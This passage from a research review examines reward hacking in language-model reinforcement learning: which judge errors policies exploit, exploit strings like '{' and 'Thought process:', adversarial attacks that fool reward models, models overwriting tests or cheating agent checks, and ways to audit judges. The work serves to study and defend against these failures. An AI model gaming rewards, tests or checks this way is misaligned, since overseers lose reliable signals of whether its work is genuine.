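The judges accepted the hacking strings equally often on hard and easy problems, but the policy exploited the judges only on hard ones. The base policy solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy set, and the reverse happened in none.

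Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. A rewarded response therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. A string that the judge accepts 61% of the time is well above average on a hard prompt but average or worse on an easy one.

Lyu and colleagues combined these effects in an *expected-advantage score*,

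$$\hat p\;\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the propensity, FPR the false-positive rate and $q$ the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. A string with a propensity of 2% and a false-positive rate of 61% scores 0.019 if $q$ is 22%, and slightly below zero if $q$ is 64%. The score raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because it gave low values to strings on easy prompts that had high exposure but were never exploited. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, and the researchers did not train on sets matched for source, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

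### The more accurate judge was easier to exploit

Comparing two of the judges directly tests whether choosing by average accuracy gives the safer reward. One is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general reasoning model. The other, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, is the same model fine-tuned to check answers. On 1,000 of the policy's own responses, half right and half wrong, the verifier was 97.9% accurate and the general model 93.3%.

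On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate verifier in all three seeds and the general model in only one. Within each seed, training started from the same policy for both judges, so the difference came from the judges. The verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the general model accepted them on 13% and 37%. For a policy that wrote "{" 2% of the time and "Thought process:" 1% of the time, the larger of the two exposures would be 3.2 rewarded responses per step with the verifier, above the 1.92 threshold, and 0.9 with the general model, below it.

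The accuracy test missed this because it contained almost none of these strings. The unmodified policy wrote them so rarely that a typical set of 1,000 responses would contain none. Huang and colleagues had seen the same ordering in their training runs with these two judges. But average accuracy does not always mislead. Another judge, xVerify-0.5B, scored 98.5%, accepted no string on more than 0.4% of problems, and was never exploited.

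### How far the exposure result extends

All of this evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. For three judges not used to set it, the threshold of 1.92 correctly predicted in eight of nine runs whether exploitation would occur. There is no evidence that it carries over to larger policies or longer runs.

The researchers also had to create the propensities they measured. Even if a judge accepted all 14 families every time, the unmodified policy would start at an exposure below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any family exploited first. Seeding isolates the effect of propensity, but natural training data may raise the rates of several behaviours together. The dose results are consistent with an effect of propensity but not conclusive. With the first four judges, the policy exploited none of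 the 112 family–run combinations at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest (p = 0.056).

Policies found such errors without seeding in the collapse onto "Thought Process:" and in five of Li and colleagues' ten runs, all described in the second section. Gupta and Joshi report that the policies in those five runs mostly settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning data can also lead a policy to such errors, though not reliably. In another study they cite, six models were fine-tuned on examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and collapsed in quality, while the other four hacked little or not at all.

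Exposure is also limited to ranking errors that somebody has thought to include. All 14 families came from earlier research, and a more capable policy may find errors outside them.

### What an exploited error costs

Exposure predicts which error a policy will exploit, but not how much quality it will lose. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this loss in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding known errors to an exact checker of decimal arithmetic. Each faulty checker also accepted some wrong answers. One, for example, accepted every response containing the word "python". The table gives the share of right answers after 500 training steps.

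| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The policies changed how they answered as well as adding the trigger word. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly solved the problem properly, so quality rose and levelled off early. With "python", the reward taught them to write code they could not run and make up its output, which works badly for arithmetic.

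Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger,

$$C(t)=\mathbb{E}_{y\in S_t}\big[A^*(y)\big]$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing trigger $t$ and $A^*$ is the advantage that an exact checker would give. It is positive if responses with the trigger are right more often than others in their group. They estimated it for three-word phrases from 10,240 responses by the base policy, then trained about 60 policies, each against a checker that accepted a different phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

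| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread together with correct solutions, even when they were rare at first, and quality levelled off below its potential. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common and faded if they were rare. The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy that learned to exploit it repeated the prompt.

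Gupta and Joshi say the loss in quality follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. This product fits the four phrases poorly. It is −0.008 for "let me verify" and −0.017 for "reason step by", but the final shares of right answers are 89% and 2%. It is more accurate to treat the two factors separately, with the sign of the conditional advantage determining the kind of damage and the initial frequency determining whether a harmful phrase spreads.

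Shang and colleagues' equation suggests why frequency matters so much for harmful phrases. The faulty checker gives the same reward to a right answer and a response with the phrase, so whichever the policy writes more often grows faster. Once nearly every response earns the reward, neither has an advantage. Right answers made up about a fifth of responses at the start, well ahead of "let me verify" but not far ahead of "reason step by". The equation may also explain why the policy did not exploit the checker when it accepted "python" responses only half the time. The average reward starts at about 0.2 and passes 0.5 as the policy learns arithmetic, after which a response that is rewarded half the time earns less than average.

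The judge's overall false-positive rate before training did little to predict these outcomes. The "python" checker's rate was very low at the start, yet the policy still collapsed. A checker that accepted answers within a margin on both sides of the truth did less damage than one that accepted them on only one side, although the one-sided checker wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" and trained normally against the checker that the other two models had failed against. These are artificial errors on one simple task, but the same outcomes appeared across three seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter policy.

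A more realistic experiment found a similar link between usefulness and discovery. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for one feature, such as self-praise or particular words, to a language-model judge's score. They trained a policy in eight settings, combining four such biases with two datasets, and it exploited the bias in six. For those six, they calculated an odds ratio between the feature and success on the real task, where 1 means no association. The policy took 460 and 478 steps to start exploiting self-praise, which had the lowest odds ratios, and 68 to 116 steps for the three features with odds ratios closest to 1. The researchers calculated these ratios from responses in the first 60 training steps, so they did not test them as predictions made beforehand.

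### The same error in different training runs

Exposure compares errors within one run, but it can fail to compare runs with different settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs on coding problems with built-in loopholes, such as letting the policy overwrite the tests. Exploiting these loopholes always earns reward, so exposure and propensity are effectively the same. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach the point where half of its responses were hacks. Even with the same starting policy, changing the order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt or the learning rate also changed when it reached that point.

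Sampling more responses per prompt could make hacking start earlier, since a rare hack is more likely to appear and earn a reward. Putting easy prompts first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard prompts for the end, where few right answers compete with the hacks, which agrees with Lyu and colleagues' result on hard problems. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a small model predicted when hacking typically started in a larger model's runs with an error of 11.3%, which was better than using five real runs of the larger model. A developer comparing judges should therefore keep the prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate the same for all of them.

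Some common errors do not spread during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming problems with weak tests, which accepted 15.3% of base-policy programs that stronger tests rejected. On inspection, about half of those programs were wrong. Over 800 training steps, the share of false positives did not grow and accuracy on held-out problems did not change. The weak tests let through different mistakes on each problem, so there was probably no single pattern that the policy could learn and reuse.

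### What a reachability-weighted accuracy should weight by

Weighting each error by its propensity is not enough, because total exposure across all kinds of wrong response is the false-positive part of the judge's average error. It is the share of the policy's responses that are wrong and accepted. When Shang and colleagues tested 13 reward models, weighting ranking accuracy by the probability of the responses also did not consistently improve its predictions.

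Exposure adds information when the developer calculates it separately for each kind of response and looks at the highest value. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, one family usually crowded out the others, so the largest exposure mattered more than the total. Including the group average gives a score for the whole judge, where lower is better:

$$E(J)=\max_c\ \hat p_c\,\frac{\text{FPR}_c-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

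Here $c$ ranges over kinds of wrong response, and $q$ comes from the prompts the developer will train on. Nobody has tested this exact score as a way of choosing judges. The closest evidence is that the highest exposure in a run predicted whether any exploitation would occur, with an AUC of 0.981 on hard problems and 0.865 on hard and easy problems together. The highest false-positive rate had AUCs of 0.944 and 0.815, so a worst-case test that ignores the policy also predicted exploitation fairly well for these 14 strings.

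The weights should also depend on the planned run. In a long run, a string that the judge almost always accepts deserves more weight than the policy's initial probability of producing it suggests, because it can overtake the first error the policy exploits. False rejections deserve much less weight than they get under a KL budget. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected every right answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and the rejections only delayed training.

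Among errors that the policy is equally likely to exploit, those with a negative conditional advantage should count most. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with an exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker once every ten steps brought the policies trained with "Certainly" and with approximate answers close to normal quality. The policy trained with "python" still collapsed at that interval, and only an exact check every second step prevented the collapse.

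## How the quantity can be estimated

To find the highest exposure, a developer needs to know which wrong responses the judge accepts, and the dangerous ones are often too rare to appear in an ordinary test set. Somebody has to search for them. Whichever definition of worst-case accuracy the developer chooses, the estimate takes five steps:

1. Fix the base policy, the prompts and the training budget, which includes the algorithm, the number of steps, the number of responses per prompt and any KL penalty.
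2. Collect responses that training could reach within that budget, and score them with the candidate judge.
3. Obtain gold labels. To find false positives, the developer only has to label the responses that the judge accepts.
4. Compute the chosen criterion, such as the accuracy of best-of-n or the lowest accuracy on any category.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other candidate judge, with the same search effort.

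Step 2 is the hardest. Drawing ordinary samples takes little compute but misses rare errors. Training a policy against the judge finds more of them, but can take as much compute as the training run the developer is planning.

### Why a search gives only an upper bound

Let $R$ be all the kinds of response that training could reach, and $S$ the kinds that the search examined. The worst-case accuracy is a minimum over $R$, but the developer can only compute it over $S$:

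$$\min_{c\in S}\ \text{accuracy}(c)\ \ge\ \min_{c\in R}\ \text{accuracy}(c)\qquad\text{if } S\subseteq R$$

The measured worst-case accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. More searching can lower it but not raise it, and a search that finds no errors leaves it at 100%, which is trivially an upper bound for any judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that withstood gradient-based attacks but that a policy still exploited in training.

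In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models tried to pass the automatic checks on 1,860 computer tasks without doing the work. They could not see the checking code. They passed 4,848 times, and a language model classified 75% of these passes as cheating. The models cheated successfully on 22% of the tasks, so at least that share is exploitable, but the other 78% may not be safe. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), an attacker that could read the checking code found exploits that blind attempts had missed.

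Developers of large models allow for this gap. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, the developers had agents look for loopholes in the tasks before training. They still audited the policy's work throughout training, because the policy might find shortcuts the agents had missed.

The inequality can fail if $S$ contains responses outside $R$. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an attacking policy against the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2. Before scoring, they replaced each token the policy wrote with another, using a fixed scramble of the vocabulary. The resulting gibberish scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for reference answers by GPT-5, and all 800 test responses outscored their references. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model does not score all nonsense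 highly. An ordinary policy would almost never write such text, so including it in $S$ can make the estimate too low.

Wrong gold labels can also make the measured worst-case accuracy lower than the true one, as can taking the lowest of several noisy estimates. The rule does not apply to the best-of-n definition, which is an average that the developer can estimate directly from samples.

### Samples from the base policy

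The method that takes the least work is to sample responses from the base policy and check the ones the judge accepts. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) did this for programming problems that come with about three tests each. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter base policy and counted those that passed these tests but failed a larger suite of about 105. Zhang then did five training runs of 400 steps each, with the small suite as the reward.

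Most of the problems where the early samples had exposed weak tests were ones where training later rewarded programs that failed the larger suite (rank correlation 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for problem difficulty). The audit needed only 4,000 programs for the 250 training problems.

It did not predict how much harm the errors would do. Policies trained on the larger suite finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead on held-out problems. The gold labels were also imperfect, since only 48% of the rewarded "false positives" were wrong programs on inspection.

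Plain samples are enough to estimate the worst case under the KL-budget definition, because it depends only on the judge's error rate on each prompt. But they are much worse at finding rare errors. For example, Lyu and colleagues' base policy wrote hacking responses so rarely that about two-thirds of samples of 4,000 responses would contain none.

Best-of-n uses the same samples to look for the candidate judge's errors by selecting the responses that the judge scores highest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, describes it as a Monte Carlo search for high-reward responses.

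One set of draws is enough for every value of $n$. Suppose the developer draws $N$ responses to a prompt and sorts them from the lowest judge score to the highest. If we pick $n$ of them at random, the response in position $i$ is the best of those picked with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

A developer can estimate the accuracy of best-of-n from a pool of $N$ responses by weighting each response's gold label by the probability that the judge would score it highest among $n$ responses drawn from the pool. With $N=1000$ and $n=100$, the judge's top 50 responses carry more than 99% of the weight, so the developer needs about 50 gold labels per prompt instead of 1,000. Every candidate judge can score the same 1,000 responses, but the developer needs gold labels for each judge's own top 50. *Whether or Where?* (2026) also uses a fixed pool and compares each response's rank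 by judge score with its true quality.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that quality commonly rises with $n$ before it falls. A single value of $n$ could lie before one judge's peak and after another's, so the whole curve is worth computing.

Best-of-n cannot move as far from the starting policy as a long training run can. Drawing 1,000 responses gives at most about 5.9 nats of KL divergence, whereas some runs in the third section had passed 13.5 nats before the policy began to exploit the judge. Reaching 13.5 nats would take about two million draws per prompt. The real gap is smaller, because some of a run's divergence has no effect on the reward. However, best-of-n also can't show a habit spreading from one prompt to others.

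### Known patterns and altered answers

A developer can test much rarer responses by writing them by hand. Lyu and colleagues' audit, described in the previous section, required 6,594 verdicts per judge. Measuring the propensities took about 5% as many responses as one training run uses. The audit needed no gold labels, because none of the strings it tested contains a solution.

Such audits can miss patterns that nobody has listed, and they can also fail to show how many prompts the judge accepts the same error on. *Wrong the Same Way* derives an approximate formula for how training on many prompts changes the probability of one wrong answer. If the judge starts to accept more different wrong answers on each prompt, every audit figure changes, but the formula's prediction does not. An answer becomes more likely when the judge rewards it on many prompts and less likely when the judge rejects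 it on most. A false-positive rate pooled over all wrong answers therefore does not show whether the judge accepts any one of them on almost every prompt.

*Fuzzing* replaces the fixed list with automatically altered answers. Software testers use the term for feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to expose bugs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to the rule-based checkers that grade mathematics, code and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software). The procedure has five stages:

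1. Write simple tasks with known answers.
2. Alter the answers by category, for example by adding a contradictory second answer or by making a program print the expected output without computing it.
3. Run each altered answer through the checker and through a stricter version of it.
4. Save both verdicts.
5. Compute the error rates from the saved records.

Ray knows whether each altered answer is right from the way it was made, so no separate gold label is necessary.

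Checkers with deliberately planted bugs accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. These rates mostly reflect which bugs were planted. Ray also tested existing open-source tools. One of them, the mathematics checker Math-Verify, accepted all ten wrong answers in one category and none of the other 50, so its false-positive rate was 17% overall and 100% on its worst category. Those ten answers contained the correct value but not in the required final-answer format, so a more lenient specification would count them as correct.

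A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong answers, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, while Math-Verify could read 90. Jsonschema, which validates structured data, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it couldn't read any of them. A developer should therefore report how many responses a checker could read alongside its false-positive rate.

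Fuzzing doesn't need a GPU, and it can adapt to the checker. When Ray spent one round altering only the answers that had already fooled the faulty checkers, every new answer fooled them too, compared with between 51% and 89% before. But fuzzing doesn't involve the policy, and Ray notes that the altered answers don't represent what a trained language model would write. A developer therefore still has to measure how likely the policy is to make each error that fuzzing finds.

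### A policy trained to fool the judge

Hand-written patterns and alterations depend on somebody's idea of what might go wrong. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a policy to find errors by itself. Their method, Adv-RM, starts with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model and uses reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

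Here $r_1$ is the score from the judge under attack and $r_2$ is the score from another reward model, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the judge's average score for the starting policy's responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The attacking policy is therefore rewarded for responses that the judge scores high and the other model scores very low.

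Adv-RM uses this disagreement, $r_1-\lambda r_2$, in place of a gold label. It keeps a response as a failure if the response passes the threshold and its disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses. To test this, Bukharin and colleagues trained two small judges on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold standard. Disagreement between the judges had almost no correlation with gold quality among the starting policy's ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacking policy's responses, where disagreement was much larger. Disagreement therefore identifies bad responses only when it is large.

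The weight $\lambda$ has to be well above 1 (the values tested were 8, 10 and 12). With equal weights, the attacking policy can earn reward from responses that both models score highly but by different amounts. The success rate in this test then fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero.

They then attacked three leading reward models. In the table, an attack succeeds if the judge prefers the attacking response to another response but the evaluator prefers the other one. For comparison, the last column uses a policy trained on the judge's score in the ordinary way, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

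| Judge under attack | Adv-RM, human evaluators | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as evaluator | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as evaluator | Ordinary over-training, human evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Human evaluators confirmed 83% of attacks on the 70-billion-parameter judge, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. The human figures come from 50 responses per method. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that such attacks can also fool language-model evaluators. A developer who used Llama 405B for gold labels would have greatly overestimated the judge's worst-case accuracy.

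The responses Adv-RM finds look little like those from ordinary training. Some repeated the prompt, inserted gibberish in the middle of a long answer or left out punctuation. Ordinary over-training often produced good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM therefore finds responses that a policy *can* learn to write if rewarded for it, which is a wider set than ordinary training would reach.

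The errors are still relevant to ordinary training. After Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacks, marked as the worse responses, to a judge's training data, ordinary policies kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as before. Ordinary policies may exploit some of the same errors, or the extra examples may make the judge more reliable on unusual responses in general.

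Training the attacking policy took 12 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 192 GPU hours, the same as training an ordinary policy against the judge. Using Adv-RM to choose among judges therefore saves no compute compared with training a policy against each one. It also misses any error that the other reward model shares with the judge.

### Decoding guided by the judge

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid training an attacker for each judge by using the judge to choose every token of the response. To find bad responses that the judge overrates, they first train a policy on preference pairs with the labels swapped, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each position they take the five most probable next tokens and keep the one with the highest value of

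$$r(x,\,y_{<i}\,v)+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $v$ is the candidate token and $\pi^-$ is the policy trained on swapped labels. The first term steers the response towards a high judge score, and the second keeps the text fluent. The judge has to score an unfinished response, which is only a rough guide to its score for the finished one.

Each response gets its label from the policy that wrote it, so a response from the swapped-label policy counts as bad. The judge fails if it scores that response above the good response in the original pair. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check how often such responses were actually bad. They also used a well-behaved policy to find good responses that the judge underrates.

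The paper shows the success rates in charts without giving numbers. The method clearly beat random edits and edits written by a language model at finding underrated good responses. It did no better than these simpler methods at finding overrated bad responses, which are the errors that training exploits. Allowing ten or more candidate tokens instead of five exposed more failures but made the text less readable.

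The responses are more fluent than gibberish, but they may still lie outside the reachable set. They come from a policy trained to be bad, not from the developer's base policy. Even from the base policy, a long response made mostly of third- or fourth-choice tokens can be practically impossible to sample. Pathmanathan and Huang themselves argue that training would not push a policy towards odd spelling or capitalization that the base policy doesn't already produce.

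The search doesn't require reinforcement learning. It takes five judge scores per token, or 1,000 for a 200-token response. A developer could run it with the real base policy, which would bring the responses closer to the reachable set. The developer would then need gold labels, because an ordinary policy produces good responses as well as bad ones.

### Short pilot runs

A pilot run trains either a smaller policy or the planned policy for a small part of the planned steps, using the candidate judge as the reward, and then checks some of the responses against gold labels. Of these methods, only a pilot run lets ordinary training determine which responses are checked. The gold labels are essential because the judge's reward can keep rising while quality falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports this in a simulation with a small neural policy.

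In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a developer can predict from a pilot and a check of the judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to explain access-control decisions, such as whether a software agent may use a certain tool, by naming the facts that determined each decision. A program can work out exactly which facts matter, so the true reward is known for every response. They used this program as the exact judge, degraded it in seven ways, and trained a policy against each version for 150 steps.

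Before training, they scored explanations of known quality to measure each judge's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They also recorded whether each judge tends to overrate or underrate explanations. The table shows five of the runs, all of which started from a true reward of 0.731.

| Judge | Selection error | Steps without any learning signal | Final true reward |
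|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11 of 150 | 0.838 |
| Can't distinguish some related facts | 0.030 | 9 of 150 | 0.844 |
| Misreads each fact 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0 of 150 | 0.678 |
| Doesn't penalize irrelevant facts | 0.208 | 68 of 150 | 0.667 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 137 of 150 | 0.714 |

The judge with the highest selection error did less harm than the judge that did not penalize irrelevant facts, whose rewards led the policy to list nearly everything. The first judge checked only whether the policy had stated the right decision. The policy nearly always had, so most groups received identical rewards and the policy learned almost nothing. A short pilot can detect this problem by measuring how often rewards differ within a group.

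Arunkumar and colleagues combined the measurements into a formula for the true reward lost, relative to training on the exact judge:

$$\text{loss}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps in which rewards differ within a group. The fitted $\beta$ was 1.81 for judges that overrate and 0.77 for judges that underrate. With $s=0.2$ and $u=0.6$, the predicted loss is 0.22 for a judge that overrates and 0.09 for one that underrates.

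When the experiment was repeated with different software and hardware, $\beta$ fell to 0.57 and 0.18, which gives losses of 0.07 and 0.02. Judges that overrate still did more harm for the same selection error, and the same kinds of failure appeared, but the size of the loss changed. The estimates are useful for predicting how training on a judge will go wrong, but not yet for predicting how much quality will be lost.

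Even full training runs are noisy measurements. Deng and colleagues used five full runs of each of eight training recipes to predict when hacking would take over in five other runs of the same recipe. The typical error was 23.5%, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the observed order. Their simulator, which needed only runs of a smaller model, reached a rank correlation of 0.85. Small pilots can therefore be more informative than a few full-size runs, although these experiments compared training recipes rather than judges. The runs used policies of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and took about 28 GPU hours each on average.

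A pilot can also stop before the policy starts exploiting the reward. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer not written in the required format, and their policy began to exploit it only at step 150. According to their fitted line for when exploitation starts, a 100-step pilot would miss any string with an exposure below about 2.7 rewarded responses per step. In 300-step runs, however, their policies exploited some strings below that level.

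### A separate search for each judge

Testing every judge on the same pool of difficult responses would favour judges whose weaknesses lie outside the pool, although it would take less work than building a pool for each judge. Bukharin and colleagues found a different weakness in each of their three judges. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B overrated repeated prompts, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model overrated gibberish inside long answers, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model overrated text without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork judge transferred only weakly to the others, and attacks on one Nemotron judge did not work on the other. On a pool built by attacking either Nemotron judge, the other would have looked robust, although attacks designed against it succeeded about 80% of the time by human evaluation.

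Fixed lists of strings have the same problem. Qwen3.6-35B, used as a judge, accepted almost none of Lyu and colleagues' strings except "{". If the list had omitted "{", the judge would have looked nearly perfect.

A better procedure is to search against each judge separately, then test all the judges on the combined results. If a response is reachable, an error found on it while attacking one judge can only tighten the upper bound for another.

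The searches for each judge's errors must also be equally thorough. Suppose two judges have the same flaw, triggered by one response in 2,000. A search of 500 responses has a 22% chance of finding it, and a search of 5,000 has a 92% chance, so the judge that gets the longer search will usually look worse. If the judges differ in speed, the developer should have them score the same number of responses rather than give them the same computing time. Each judge will score the same number of responses in the planned run, so a slow judge gives the policy just as many chances to find an error.

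## Why the estimates are statistically fragile

Worst-case accuracy estimates are noisy even when every judge gets an equally thorough search, because they depend on rare responses, small categories or the lowest of many measurements. Collecting more data does not always help.

### Reweighting to a distant policy

The fourth section wrote a judge's accuracy on the ideal trained policy as a weighted average over the base policy's responses. A developer could therefore try to estimate that accuracy without training, by sampling $n$ responses from the base policy and weighting each one by how much more often the trained policy $\pi$ would write it:

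$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_0(y_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{J(x,y_i)=G(x,y_i)\}$$

Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that it needs roughly $e^{\text{KL}}$ samples, where KL is the KL divergence of the trained policy from the base policy. About that many are also enough if the logarithm of the weight varies little across the trained policy's responses.

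Suppose, as a simple case, that training keeps only a share $p$ of the base policy's output. The KL divergence is then $\log(1/p)$, and $1/p$ samples from the base policy contain, on average, one response that the trained policy would still produce.

| KL divergence | Example | Samples needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 nats | Ideal policy with β = 0.1 and scores replaced by ranks | 4 |
| 4.5 nats | Best-of-256 | 90 |
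| 5 nats | Lower end of the divergences at which judge hacking began in one setting | 150 |
| 13.5 nats | Lower end in the other setting | 730,000 |
| 15 nats | | 3.3 million |

The table gives the sample sizes at which the estimate starts to work. The theorem's error bound for $e^{\text{KL}+t}$ responses includes the term $e^{-t/4}$, and reducing this term to 0.1 takes 10,000 times as many responses as the table gives. Chatterjee and Diaconis say their bounds may not be tight, so the real requirement may be lower.

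A sample that is too small can also look reliable. The developer has to divide by the sum of the weights because the ideal policy's normalizing constant is unknown. With 400 times too few samples, there is at least a 95% chance that every sampled response has less than a twentieth of the weight of a typical response from the trained policy. The estimate is then based entirely on responses that the trained policy may hardly ever write.

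*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives a similar requirement by a different argument. However unevenly we weight $N$ samples, the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights cannot exceed $\log N$, so 1,000 samples cannot represent a policy much more than 6.9 nats away from the one that generated them. Sanz-Alonso suggests monitoring the *effective sample size*, which is $N$ divided by the exponential of that divergence. If one of 1,000 responses has half of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size is 63.

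This check detects uneven weights but not missing responses. If the sample contains none of the responses that training will amplify, the weights can be nearly equal and the effective sample size close to $N$.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a developer samples $n$ responses and finds no judge errors of a certain kind. If the true rate of such errors is $\varepsilon$, the chance of this result is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

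$$\varepsilon = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a sample of $n$ responses contains no errors of a given kind, the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate is about $3/n$, because $\ln 20\approx 3.0$. A sample of 4,000 responses with no such errors is therefore consistent with a rate as high as 0.075%. At that rate, a run of 76,800 responses would contain about 58 such errors even if training never made them more common. To show with the same confidence that a kind of response has a probability below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of responses in the planned run, the developer needs about $3N$ samples that contain no responses of that kind.

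Not every run needs so strict a limit. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, with 256 responses per step, a limit of 0.075% allows at most 0.19 rewarded errors per step. The policies exploited no errors that were rewarded fewer than 1.92 times per step, and 400 clean samples would have been enough to rule out rates that high. With 4,096 responses per step, though, a limit of 0.075% allows 3.1 rewarded errors per step. The developer also needs the limit to hold for every kind of error at once. For 14 kinds, replacing 5% with 5%/14 raises the bound to about $5.6/n$, or 0.14% for 4,000 samples.

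Small samples can also hide differences. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. With one response per request, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, Llama-3.1-8B complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 63.9%. Two judges that look equally safe in a small test could likewise differ in a larger one.

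### Methods for rare events

Importance sampling can measure rare events with far fewer samples if the samples come from a model that produces those events often. Angell and colleagues built such a model by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, here to make compliance more likely. To keep the steered model close to the original, they could mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They then weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model.

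Estimates made with a steered model matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of about one in 10,000. The ordinary estimates are themselves uncertain, since ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. A developer could use the same method to estimate how often the base policy writes a response that the judge wrongly accepts. This requires the policy's weights and a steered model that makes the same errors as the base policy.

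The results for one prompt may not carry over to another. When Angell and colleagues had a language model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated chance of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%.

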